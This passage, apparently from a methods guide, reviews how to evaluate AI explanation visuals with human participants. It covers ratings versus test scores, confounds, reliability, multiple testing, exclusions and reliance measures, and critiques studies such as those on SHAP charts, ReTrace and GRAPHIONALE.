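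Explanations can also change people's opinion of what an AI can do. Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Competence*, showed 160 people pictures, a question about each, and an AI's answer. Half the participants also saw a sentence explaining the answer. Everyone saw the pictures in colour, but the AI had received half of them in greyscale. For that half, the researchers chose questions that the AI had answered correctly in colour but wrongly in greyscale.

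For the greyscale pictures, explanations raised the average rating of the AI's competence from about 1.7 to 2.0 out of 5, and of its ability to recognise colours from about 1.7 to 2.2, although it had no colours to recognise. The explanations often mentioned plausible colours, such as green trees. Sieker and colleagues call this an illusion of competence, though a small one, since people still rated the AI poorly. Explanations also raised ratings of its ability to recognise shapes, and some of that increase may have been justified, because shapes are visible in greyscale.

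In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) describe a dashboard that shows bank staff how language models perform on tests of requirements such as privacy and toxicity. Ten people, nine of them AI researchers, answered six factual questions using raw result files and then six similar ones using the dashboard. They got 27 of 60 right with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard, where individual scores ranged from 1 to 5 out of 6. The nine of the ten who completed a questionnaire rated the dashboard's usefulness at 4.36 out of 5 on average.

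The high rating and the uneven scores are compatible. Seven people did better with the dashboard than with the files and nobody did worse, so most had good reason to call it useful. But a designer who looked only at the rating would have missed that people did worse with the dashboard at counting the tests the researchers had run. Seven of ten succeeded with the raw files and only three with the dashboard, which groups tests together.

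People also gave an average rating of 4.11 out of 5 to an item about launching an evaluation on their own. Of the nine who tried, five succeeded on the first attempt. This comparison is more direct because the rating and the task are about the same action.

### Where ratings and scores agree

In Xuan and colleagues' study of disease-risk explanations, people broadly had a better understanding of the information in the explanations they rated easier to understand. The decision surface did well on both measures, and the full model did badly on both. A designer choosing between those two displays could have relied on the ratings.

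The same ratings would have been a poor guide to how well people recognised when they couldn't infer an answer from an explanation. Participants did this best with the counterfactual, even though they thought it was hard to understand and not detailed enough.

The relationship between confidence and accuracy can even reverse depending on the type of explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people had to work out what goal an AI agent was pursuing. More confident answers were more likely to be right with one type of explanation but more likely to be wrong with another. People rated the two types about equally easy to use and understand, although accuracy differed between them by about 20 percentage points. Researchers who find that confidence predicts accuracy for one visual therefore can't assume that it will for another.

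The largest of these studies found only a weak relationship between how people rated explanations and how accurately they answered questions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions with an AI's help and then rate its explanations on 30 items. The ratings correlated at 0.56 with trust but only at 0.15 with accuracy, which means they account for about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

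### Why a correlation can be low

The correlation between ratings and scores can be low even when people judge their own understanding well. If everyone gets the same score, for example, there are no differences for the ratings to predict. Seven of the ten people who used the VERA dashboard scored 5, so any correlation with their ratings would depend almost entirely on the other three. Asking people to find the longest bar on the loan chart would cause the same problem, because nearly everyone would succeed.

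Scores can also vary by chance. In the heatmap study, guessing on 20 two-way questions would give a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the group with the worst heatmaps had one of 12.5. By a rough calculation, only about a fifth of the variation in that group's scores reflected real differences between people, and the rest was luck, which ratings cannot predict. We should therefore expect the near-zero correlations found in that group and in the 70 per cent group, even if people judged themselves fairly well.

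Scores in the 85 per cent group were more reliable, with real differences between people accounting for about two thirds of the variation. The near-zero correlations in that group are therefore better evidence that ratings stopped reflecting understanding, though with 51 people the margin of error is still nearly 0.3 either way.

Researchers can estimate how much unreliable measures weaken a correlation:

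expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of scores)

Reliability here is the share of variation in scores or ratings that reflects real differences between people. If understanding and ratings truly correlate at 0.6, but the ratings have a reliability of 0.7 and a short test has a reliability of 0.4, the expected measured correlation is only about 0.32. Using more task questions and several rating items about the same thing would increase reliability.

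The rating and the test may also measure different things. In the study of 286 people, the rating items were about the explanations, but the test questions were about imaginary people's preferences and decisions. Someone could answer many of these questions by using common sense or by accepting the AI's suggestion, which was right 70 per cent of the time. The correlation of 0.15 is therefore weak evidence of whether people knew how well they had understood the explanations.

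People also use rating scales differently, so one officer's 4 may mean the same as another's 6. A simple way around both problems is to ask officers, after the test but before they see their results, "How many of the eight questions do you think you got right?" An officer who says six but got three right has overestimated by three. This estimate can be compared directly with the score, though it doesn't replace a rating of the chart.

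### Four combinations of rating and score

Averages can't show who is confident and wrong. Suppose 40 people see each of two charts, rate their understanding and take a test. On both charts, 24 people give a high rating and 24 get a high score:

| | Chart A | Chart B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating, high score | 22 | 14 |
| High rating, low score | 2 | 10 |
| Low rating, high score | 2 | 10 |
| Low rating, low score | 14 | 6 |

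With chart A, ratings are a good guide to scores. With chart B, they are useless: 14 of the 24 people who say they understand score well, but so do 10 of the 16 who say they don't. (The researchers should decide what counts as high before they see the data, and remember that people close to the line could easily have landed on the other side.)

When people say they understand the chart and also score well, the chart may be working, or the questions may be too easy. The designer should check whether people can also predict a new applicant's score and recognise what the chart doesn't show. Even people who can do this won't necessarily make better decisions with the AI, as Zana Buçinca and colleagues argued in 2020.

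People who give low ratings and also score low know that they don't understand the visual. Their comments may point to a missing label or an unexplained baseline. The designer should also check how long they spent on the questions. One participant in the VERA study gave up on seven of twelve questions, and redesigning the dashboard might not have changed that.

When people score high but rate their understanding low, the designer should read their written reasons. Some people will have guessed, and *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* warns that others can recognise a right answer in a list without being able to produce it. But the low rating may also be accurate. Of the 23 people who predicted the AI well with correct heatmaps, 11 couldn't describe the pattern it used. If people can use the loan chart but say they don't understand the model, they may need an explanation of its overall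 behaviour more than a clearer chart.

High ratings with low scores are the most worrying combination, because people who think they understand have no reason to ask for help. The designer should first check that the chart is faithful to the model and that the ratings and questions are about the same thing. If they are, the designer should then check whether people made the same mistake, since those who read too much into a chart can be more confident than those who don't. Suppose most of them say that clearing the debt would add 12 points. The designer could add a note that the bar compares this applicant with the average one, then put the same question to new people. Their ratings alone wouldn't show whether the note had worked, because people already said they understood before it was added.

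## When can a result be credited to the visual?

Suppose the designer adds the note to the loan chart, explaining that each bar compares the applicant with the average, and tests the revised chart on new participants. Before the change, 40 per cent avoided the wrong answer about clearing the debt, and now 65 per cent do. The note may have helped, but the new participants may also know more about lending, or the designer may have improved the tutorial at the same time.

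To credit the note, the designer needs two groups that differ only in whether they saw it. The same applies to comparing a chart with no chart, or one kind of chart with another. Several other things can raise a score:

| Rival cause | Example with the loan chart | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | People choose debt because they know lenders dislike it | A group with no explanation, or invented inputs |
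| Chart literacy | One group has more people who read charts at work | Random assignment and a pre-test |
| The tutorial | The practice case has the same answer as a test question | The same practice questions for every group, and new cases in the test |
| Practice | Everyone sees the new chart second | Counterbalanced order |
| Extra information | The new chart prints a number that the old one left out | A text version with the same content |
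| Questions that suit one display | A question asks for a total that only one chart prints | Several types of question, from someone who hasn't seen the displays |

### What people already know

Of the 40 people who saw the loan chart in the earlier example, 26 correctly said that debt lowered the score the most. Suppose another 40 see the applicant's details and the score of 54 but no bars, and 22 of them choose debt. The chart's contribution is then 10 percentage points, not 65. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 21 points either way, so the chart may have contributed nothing. (Shymanski and colleagues also included a group with empty explanations, which controls for having something to read.)

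Participants often know something about the topic. In the credit-card study by Xuan and colleagues, only 8 per cent of the 316 participants reported no knowledge of credit applications, and 71 per cent reported at least some.

What people already know can change what an explanation appears to do. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judging claims with an AI's help rated one kind of explanation as more useful than no explanation only when they knew nothing about the claim. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people how familiar they were with each question. Those who already knew how to solve a problem were most accurate when they saw the AI's solution without any explanation. An average over everyone would mix people who needed the explanation with people who didn't.

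Researchers can remove most of the influence of prior knowledge by inventing the topic, as Nyberg and colleagues did with their fictitious skin condition. A lender could rename the inputs "factor A" through "factor D". This tests more directly whether people can read the bars, but it is less realistic because loan officers combine the chart with what they know.

A difference in results can also come from the topic rather than the visual. Truss and colleagues gave each visual its own scenario because some methods work only with certain kinds of data. The beeswarm plot, which got the lowest rating for understanding, was about manufacturing quality, while the partial dependence plot was about bike rentals. The low rating could partly reflect how little most people know about manufacturing. Kaufman and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same seven loan scenarios for all six of their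 visuals.

### Pre-tests and their limits

Random assignment is the main protection against differences between people, because it spreads skilled chart readers across the groups by chance. A pre-test shows whether the groups are balanced and lets researchers adjust for any imbalance. It can also show who benefits from a chart, if it measures the right skill.

A general test of chart literacy may not predict how well people understand a chart's message. In *Do Visualization Literacy Assessment Tests Account for High-Level Visualization Comprehension?*, Ambati, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people the Mini-VLAT, the short multiple-choice test that was too easy in the critique study. Each person also wrote what they understood from 16 real charts, mostly from news outlets and public data sources. Two coders graded how closely each description matched the designer's message. Mini-VLAT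 scores didn't significantly predict the grades (p = 0.58).

The result is less decisive than Ambati and colleagues' conclusion that the Mini-VLAT doesn't account for this broader kind of comprehension. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that each extra point on the test could have multiplied the odds of a better match by between 0.79 and 1.14. Scores ran from 3 to 11, so the highest scorers could have had nearly three times the odds of the lowest scorers, or less than a sixth of their odds. Still, it isn't safe to assume that someone with a high score will understand an explanation visual. A better pre-test for the loan chart would use a similar chart on another subject, such as rainfall above and below the monthly average.

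People may also read a chart well but not know how the method behind it works. In *Model Literacy*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 47 students on PCA and t-SNE, two methods that reduce data with many measurements to points on a flat scatterplot. Separate questions covered reading scatterplots, how each method works, and drawing conclusions from its plots. Those who knew more about a method tended to draw better conclusions, especially with PCA, whose axes are harder to interpret.

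This is a correlation, and stronger students may have done better on everything. Some were also told the topics in advance and could revise. But the separate questions are a good idea. If people can compare the bars on the loan chart but can't say what the baseline means, redrawing the bars won't help much.

### Words, pictures, both or neither

Comparison with a group that saw no explanation can show that the explanation helped, but not that its visual format did. The same information might have helped just as much if it had been presented as text. For the loan chart, a comparison with a plain table of the same four contributions would test this.

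Nyberg and colleagues included both comparisons in their study of Bayesian networks, the diagrams that show how probabilities depend on one another. They randomly assigned 124 people to four groups of about 31. One group read explanations in words, another saw nearly the same information as colours and animations on the diagram, a third got both, and the fourth saw only the ordinary diagram. All four groups practised on the same questions and had the scale that defined terms such as "moderately increases".

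On the three types of question where explanations helped, each group given explanations scored 0.21 to 0.51 marks more per question than the group without them, a large gain when a right answer earned one mark. On a fourth type, which required people to combine the explanation with a further inference, the researchers detected no benefit.

Participants did about equally well with words alone and pictures alone, so most of the credit seems to belong to the information the two shared. No difference between them was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Participants did better with both than with pictures alone on questions about the effect of a single observation. The paper also reports that they did better with both than with words alone on questions about paths through the diagram (p < 0.05), but its appendix gives p = 0.075 for that comparison.

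The test may have been slightly unfair to the visual. When the right answer was "greatly increases", people with the written explanation could find those words in it, while people with the visual had to interpret a dark green arrow. By chance, the visual group also scored lower on a spatial reasoning test than the group without explanations, averaging 43 per cent compared with 62. Adjusting for this difference didn't change the conclusions.

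### One chart each, or several

In a between-subject design, each person sees one chart, while in a within-subject design, each person sees several and researchers compare each person's results across charts. The within-subject comparison is more precise because people differ so much from each other.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a person's scores on two charts correlate at 0.6. In a between-subject study with 40 people per chart, the difference in mean scores has a margin of error of about 8.8 points. The margin falls to about 5.5 points in a within-subject study with only 40 people in total.

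People who see more than one chart learn from the first, which can affect their answers about the next. Researchers therefore counterbalance the order, so that each chart comes first equally often. They also need a different applicant for each chart, and should vary which applicant appears with which chart in case one applicant is easier to assess.

Counterbalancing works best when practice helps equally in either order. If, for example, seeing a bar chart first helps people read a more complicated chart, but not the other way round, the average over both orders will overstate how well people understand the complicated chart on its own. Researchers can check for this by analysing only the first chart each person saw, but that comparison is between-subject and less precise.

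### Many answers from one person

If ten people answer 20 questions each, the researchers have 200 answers but much less information than 200 people would provide. Someone who thinks the bars start from zero may get many questions wrong for the same reason. A common formula for the loss is:

effective number of answers = total answers ÷ (1 + (answers per person − 1) × correlation)

If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 answers estimate the average score about as precisely as 30 independent answers would. Treating them as 200 independent answers would make the result look far more certain than it is.

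Mixed-effects models handle this by giving each person, and often each question, its own adjustment:

log-odds of a right answer = overall average + effect of the chart + person's ability − question's difficulty

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. The model estimates the chart's effect directly and treats the people and questions as samples from larger groups. But it assumes that the chart helps equally on every question. If a single odd question could make one chart look better, researchers should also let the chart's effect vary between questions. The estimate will then include more uncertainty about whether the chart would also do better on new questions.

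### Three ways to draw the same attributions

Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, used many of these methods to compare three common charts: a bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot. A waterfall plot starts each bar where the last one ended, so that people can follow the running total. A force plot packs the positive and negative contributions into one horizontal bar, as if they were pushing against each other.

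The charts explained a model's price predictions for two houses in Boston. Each participant saw two of the three charts, one for each house, with the order of charts and houses counterbalanced. They answered nine questions per chart: two on which inputs had the largest effect, four on whether effects were positive or negative, and three on the combined contribution of several inputs. The first experiment had 267 participants after exclusions.

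The percentages below come from a calculation with the published mixed-effects model. They are the estimated chances that a typical participant would answer correctly, averaged over both orders:

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Participants did worse with the force plot on questions about size and additivity. Collaris and colleagues report that this happened mainly when the force plot came first, and suggest that people who had already seen another chart found it easier to read. The model's coefficients support this for additivity but not for size, where the gap didn't shrink when the force plot came later.

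The paper also says that bar charts and waterfall plots performed equally well, but the lack of significant differences in the model's main comparisons doesn't show that. The waterfall plot's best estimate is 7 points higher on additivity, which its design emphasises, and the paper reports no separate test of that gap. The recommendation to use bar charts because they are simpler is still reasonable, and the researchers call it tentative.

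In a second experiment, 279 new people saw redesigned versions. The waterfall plot now read from top to bottom, and the force plot had positive contributions on the right. Neither change helped noticeably. The force plot was still horizontal while the others were vertical, so the study can't separate the effect of depicting contributions as pushing forces from the effect of the layout.

Collaris and colleagues expected people with more visual familiarity, cognitive skill or experience with AI to get more from the complicated charts. They found no such pattern for visual familiarity or AI knowledge, even with all 546 people combined. Cognitive skill had small and inconsistent effects. For example, people with high scores did somewhat better on additivity with the bar chart, but not with the waterfall plot.

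The study's conclusion that its advice applies to users of any skill level goes too far. Participants rated their own skills, and those ratings may be inaccurate. They also all had at least a bachelor's degree, so the study provides little evidence about people with less education.

For all three charts, some direction questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if an input increased, which SHAP values alone can't show. Even so, 91 per cent of participants said the price would rise or fall. The researchers suspect that participants relied on common sense, since people expect more crime to make a house cheaper. Invented inputs would have helped to distinguish this from misreading the chart. Excluding the two lowest-scoring questions, one of which asked about an increase, didn't change the main findings.

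### When the display contains the answer

Newer interfaces often change several things at once. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tests ReTrace, a tool that turns the long text a language model writes while working out an answer into an interactive picture. One version shows the phases of the reasoning as boxes, and another shows them as a timeline. Each of the 18 participants used both versions and the raw text, on three different problems, in a counterbalanced order.

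One question was what percentage of the reasoning the model spent checking its work. The median error was 0.3 percentage points with either visual and 14.6 with the raw text. But both visuals displayed this percentage, so people only had to find it, and Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the display made the task straightforward. The visuals therefore help anyone who wants the number, but this result isn't evidence that people understood the reasoning better.

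People also summarized the model's strategy better with the visuals, scoring a median of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for the raw text. But the visuals included summaries of each phase, written by another language model, that the raw text lacked. One participant compared the raw text to "a book without chapters". Adding the same headings and summaries to the raw text would show whether the visual format itself helped.

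Other questions showed no clear advantage. When participants had to find the point at which the model became confident, 13 of 18 succeeded with the boxes, 11 with the raw text and 8 with the timeline. Nearly everyone could tell whether the model's final answer was right (17 with the boxes, 17 with the raw text and 16 with the timeline), so that question was too easy to reveal a difference even if there was one.

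### What 8 out of 10 can tell us

If 8 of 10 people answer a question correctly, the true success rate among similar people could easily be much higher or lower than 80 per cent. One standard way to find the range is to keep every rate p that satisfies:

|0.8 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ 10)

If eight out of ten readers answer correctly, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 49 to 94 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a chart that only about half of readers understand and with one that almost everyone understands. With 80 right out of 100, the interval narrows to 71 to 87 per cent. In the heart-disease study, all five participants gave the same answer, but even that is compatible with a true rate of 57 per cent.

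Comparisons are even less certain. If 8 of 10 people succeed with one chart and 6 of 10 with another, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 39 points.

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of showing how several language models reached an answer: a graph that merged the steps the models had in common, a transcript of the models debating, and 12 separate attempts with a vote count. Eighteen students each examined six problems, two in each format. For each problem, they had to say which point most attempts relied on and where the disagreeing attempts diverged.

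The people who wrote the answer key never saw the graphs, every problem appeared equally often in each format, and participants didn't know which format the researchers had invented. Accuracy was 82 per cent with the graph, 82 per cent with the vote counts and 79 per cent with the debate. No difference was significant, and the paper says that people did "equally well across formats".

The study found no difference in accuracy between the formats, but showing that there is none would require much more data. Each format had 72 answers, so the percentages correspond to about 59, 59 and 57 right answers. Even if all the answers were independent, true accuracy with the graph could be anywhere from 10 percentage points below accuracy with the debate to 16 points above it.

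To show that two formats are about equal, researchers must first decide the largest difference they would ignore, then show that every plausible difference is smaller than that. If they would ignore differences of up to 5 points, just reducing the margin of error to that size would take about 490 independent answers per format at this level of accuracy.

The evidence that the graph saved effort is better. On a five-point scale, participants rated it 0.9 points easier than the vote counts (p = 0.015). They were also faster with it, taking a median of 3.4 minutes per problem compared with 5.1, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Fourteen of the 18 preferred the graph for future use, which by the same formula as above is compatible with a true rate of 55 to 91 per cent. Parulekar and colleagues can reasonably say that people found the graph less work, but we still don't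 know whether people understood as much with it.

### Many tests in one study

When there is no real difference, a test with a significance threshold of 0.05 will still show one about 5 per cent of the time. With five such independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, had 16 AI researchers and practitioners look for faults in AI-written explanations and in the automated scores that rate them. Everyone used both a simple table and an interactive display with linked charts and filters. The two interfaces contained the same types of information, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one in the ReTrace study. Participants then rated each interface on five statements:

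| What participants rated | p-value |
|---|---|
| Understanding how well the automated scores perform | 0.011 |
| Understanding the quality of the explanations | 0.015 |
| Efficiency | 0.150 |
| Trust in the automated scores | 0.254 |
| Transparency of the scores | 0.658 |

The first two look significant, and both favour the interactive display. But the researchers describe these tests as exploratory and didn't adjust them for the number of comparisons. Under Holm's method, a common adjustment, none of the five results counts as significant unless the smallest p-value is at most 0.05 ÷ 5, or 0.01. Here it is 0.011, so none does. The display may still have affected the ratings, but confirming the two promising results would take a new study with those two questions chosen in advance.

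Participants also flagged more potential problems with the interactive display, 2.44 on average compared with 1.69 (p = 0.04). The plausible range for the difference is 0.04 to 1.47, so the benefit could be almost nothing or nearly a doubling. This was one of two performance measures, and it would also fail the first step of Holm's correction, which for two tests has a threshold of 0.025. Nobody checked whether the flagged problems were real. A display that makes unusual scores easy to find could lead people to flag more genuine faults, more false ones, or both. Hossain and colleagues could have planted known faults and counted how many of them participants found.

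Correcting for multiple tests works only if readers know how many tests the researchers ran. Researchers who try ten questions, three ways of scoring them and two rules for excluding participants have 60 possible analyses, and can easily find one that favours their chart. The best protection is to publish the main question and the analysis plan before collecting data, and to label everything else as exploratory.

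### Who gets left out

Excluding participants can create a difference where there was none. Suppose two groups of 40 people each see a different loan chart, and 24 in each group answer correctly. Chart B is so confusing that ten of the people who got it wrong also fail an attention check at the end. If the researchers exclude those ten, chart B's score rises from 60 to 80 per cent, and the more confusing chart looks better.

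It is safer to exclude people before assigning them to a chart. In the Bayesian network study, 55 people dropped out, ran out of time or failed the introductory tutorial before the researchers formed the four groups. Losing them couldn't favour one kind of explanation, but the results apply only to people who could pass the tutorial. After assignment, only two or three people in each group failed to finish.

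Researchers who have to exclude people later should set and report the rule as they would for chatbot-written reasons, and repeat the analysis with everyone included. When people gave up without answering, researchers can count the missing answers as wrong. If chart B does better only when its most confused readers are left out, its advantage comes from the exclusions.

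## Do high scores and ratings predict better decisions with the AI?

Suppose a loan officer gets full marks on a test about the loan chart. The next application arrives with a score, a recommendation to refuse, and a four-bar chart. The officer now has to decide whether to lend, rather than explain what the bars mean. They may already have an opinion, and they can agree with the model without looking at the chart. To improve the decision, they have to look at the chart, notice when the recommendation is wrong, and act on what they noticed.

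Many people look only briefly at an AI's explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had 283 people predict whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Most also saw feature attributions, as a coloured table, a text or a bar chart. In 45 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told people to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent missed it. That was an easy case in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. But some participants took several minutes over other cases, so they weren't under the time pressure that a busy loan officer might face.

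### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice from an AI, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, uses these definitions.

To measure both, a lender could give an officer 20 past applications from borrowers whose repayment record it knows. For each one, the officer makes a decision, sees the model's recommendation and chart, and then makes a final decision. Suppose the model is right about 14 applications and wrong about six:

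| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer agreed from the start | 9 | 1 |
| Officer switched to the model's answer | 2 | 3 |
| Officer kept a different answer | 3 | 2 |

The officer ended up following 11 of the 14 right recommendations and four of the six wrong ones:

- over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations = 4 ÷ 6, or 67 per cent
- under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations = 3 ÷ 14, or 21 per cent.

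Thirteen of the final decisions were right, compared with 14 of the officer's first decisions and 14 of the model's. The officer and the model did slightly worse together than either did alone.

Researchers need to report both rates, because someone who follows every recommendation has no under-reliance but total over-reliance. The overall rate of agreement can't replace these two rates. This officer agreed with the model on 15 of 20 applications. Another officer who followed all 14 right recommendations and one of the six wrong ones would also agree on 15, but would make 19 right decisions.

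Nine of the 11 right recommendations that the officer followed matched the officer's first decision, so they don't show any reliance on the model. Spillner and colleagues therefore count only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. By that measure, the officer's over-reliance and under-reliance are both 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent. The same 20 decisions can give an under-reliance of 21 or 60 per cent, so readers need to know which formula the researchers used. In the study of university students, people switched to the AI's answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong, which means 52 per cent under-reliance and 34 per cent over-reliance.

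Asking people to decide before they see the score may change their final decision. Spillner and colleagues found that people were less likely to give up their first choice the longer they had spent on it. An officer who normally sees the score straight away might rely on it more than this kind of study suggests.

When there are more than two possible answers, people can reject wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer. In these cases, researchers also measure error recovery, which is how often people replace the AI's wrong answer with the right one.

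### Buçinca's two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether the usual measures predict how well people decide. Participants saw photos of 24 meals and a simulated AI's judgments of whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time. Its explanations either showed four photos of meals it had identified as similar or listed the ingredients it had recognised. Some explanations contained visible mistakes, such as listing avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

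In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, the paper's term for a simpler stand-in for the real task. They learned the true fat content and used the explanation to predict the AI's answer, which is a form of forward simulation. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves: 65 with the AI's recommendations and explanations, 19 with recommendations alone, and 18 without AI. The 65 people saw both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session.

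| | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI with similar photos | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI with similar photos more | 58% | 35% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with similar photos | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

(In the prediction task, the accuracy figures are for cases with faulty explanations.)

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. When they made real decisions, they preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A researcher who ran only the prediction task would have found no difference in accuracy and missed the 15-point gap.

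Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People found the ingredient lists more demanding in the prediction task, which required studying them. When judging meals, they could skip that work and accept the recommendation, perhaps assuming that an AI that gave such detailed explanations was competent.

The evidence against ratings is stronger than the evidence against prediction tasks. Across all 24 meals, the two explanations led to similar accuracy in both experiments, so the prediction task was not misleading on that measure. Attention was also not the only difference between the tasks, since only one group knew the true fat content. But the 15-point gap comes from comparing the same 65 people with both explanations, and the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

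Higher ratings did accompany higher accuracy in one comparison. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more helpful and easier to understand than people who saw only recommendations did, and they were also more accurate, at 74 per cent compared with 68. People with no AI scored 46 per cent. The 6-point gain from explanations is less certain than the published p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test seems to treat 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent.

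In a smaller study, eleven people, mostly graduate students, judged the meals in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar photos, as most people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made people study them more carefully, much as asking for written reasons may do. The different participants could also explain the result. With only eleven people, the true share who preferred the similar photos could be anywhere from 43 to 90 per cent.

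### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, an earlier set of experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested prediction and decisions in the same people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight inputs. Only some participants could see how much each input added to the price. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

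People who saw the workings of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs, although following the two-input model would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

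The numbers probably distracted people from the apartment. When the researchers added a note about the unusual combination of rooms, the difference essentially disappeared. People who could see the workings also did better in an experiment that asked for their own estimates before they saw the model. Similarly, a loan officer could study four bars and overlook that the applicant's stated income is implausible for the job.

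*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* defends prediction tasks. It accepts that success on them may not lead to better decisions, but calls the ability to predict an AI "a minimal requirement". If an explanation can't help people predict the AI in a controlled test, where they have no other knowledge to draw on, it is unlikely to help them in practice.

That is a good reason to drop a chart that fails the test, but it isn't a strict rule. Someone who sees "bacon" listed for a plate of beets can reject the AI's answer without being able to predict its next one. So can an officer who notices that the chart gives the wrong debt for an applicant.

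Later results on decisions are mixed. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven studies found that explanations or other interventions improved appropriate reliance, five found that they worsened it, and six found no clear effect. Nearly all the studies tested novices. Researchers who worked with professional fraud analysts report on AIhub that LIME, SHAP and a third method did not improve the analysts' decisions.

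*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, or 2 to 4 percentage points, though the gain was barely statistically significant. The study detected no loss in people's ability to override wrong advice, but its test was too imprecise to rule one out.

### Graphs of an AI's reasoning

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use a language model's reasoning better when they see it as a graph. Boxes contained short claims, and coloured lines showed which claims supported or opposed others. A comparison group read the same reasoning as organised text.

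The 204 participants worked on either verbal logic puzzles or visual puzzles, in which they had to choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They answered each of 15 questions, read the AI's reasoning, and could then change their answer. For five questions, the researchers deliberately supplied reasoning for a wrong answer. The table shows how results with the graph differed from results with text:

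| | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | −14 points | No significant change |
| Under-reliance | No significant change | +19 points |
| Error recovery | +13 points | −23 points |
| Satisfaction rating | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Rated effort | +0.53 | +0.94 |

For both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse decisions. A designer who relied on satisfaction would have chosen the wrong format both times. (The paper calls the first two measures over-trust and under-trust, but they come from people's answers and not from ratings.)

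The benefit for verbal puzzles came from the hard questions, where the graph cut over-reliance by 20 points, and it seemed to help mainly people who enjoy effortful thinking. For the visual puzzles, the graph described shapes in words, separate from the picture, and participants asked for highlights on the picture itself.

People who saw the graph rejected more of the AI's right answers but didn't accept significantly more of its wrong ones. Error recovery also fell, so they probably often replaced the AI's wrong answer with another wrong one. This looks more like confusion than misplaced trust. It doesn't fit well with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding and made flawed reasoning about the visual puzzles more credible.

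The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to spot. The researchers asked a language model to justify wrong answers chosen at random, and its justifications often contained false claims or conclusions that didn't follow. A model's reasoning may be more plausible when it makes its own mistake.

### Finding the faulty step

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for a language model's reasoning. Fifty people looked for errors in examples of each, some of which contained one planted mistake. They later chose the format they preferred overall. These are the results for four of the formats:

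| Format | Preferred it | Found the faulty step | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its use | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

The gap between preference and performance is less clear than Lim and colleagues suggest. They conclude that people prefer structured formats but check reasoning better with plain steps. However, participants preferred the plan to plain steps by only 13 votes to 11. They also rated plain steps easiest to understand and most often chose them as the best format for detecting errors, and both opinions matched the results.

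The false-alarm rates are uncertain too. Each person saw each format only once in this task, with or without an error, so 7.7 and 20.8 per cent probably represent about 2 people out of 26 and 5 out of 24. Chance could easily produce that difference, and the paper reports no significance tests for it. The difference in finding the faulty step is much larger: 95.5 per cent of people found it in the plain steps and 57.1 per cent in the plan. But the researchers had to plant a separate error in each format, and some errors may have been harder to find.

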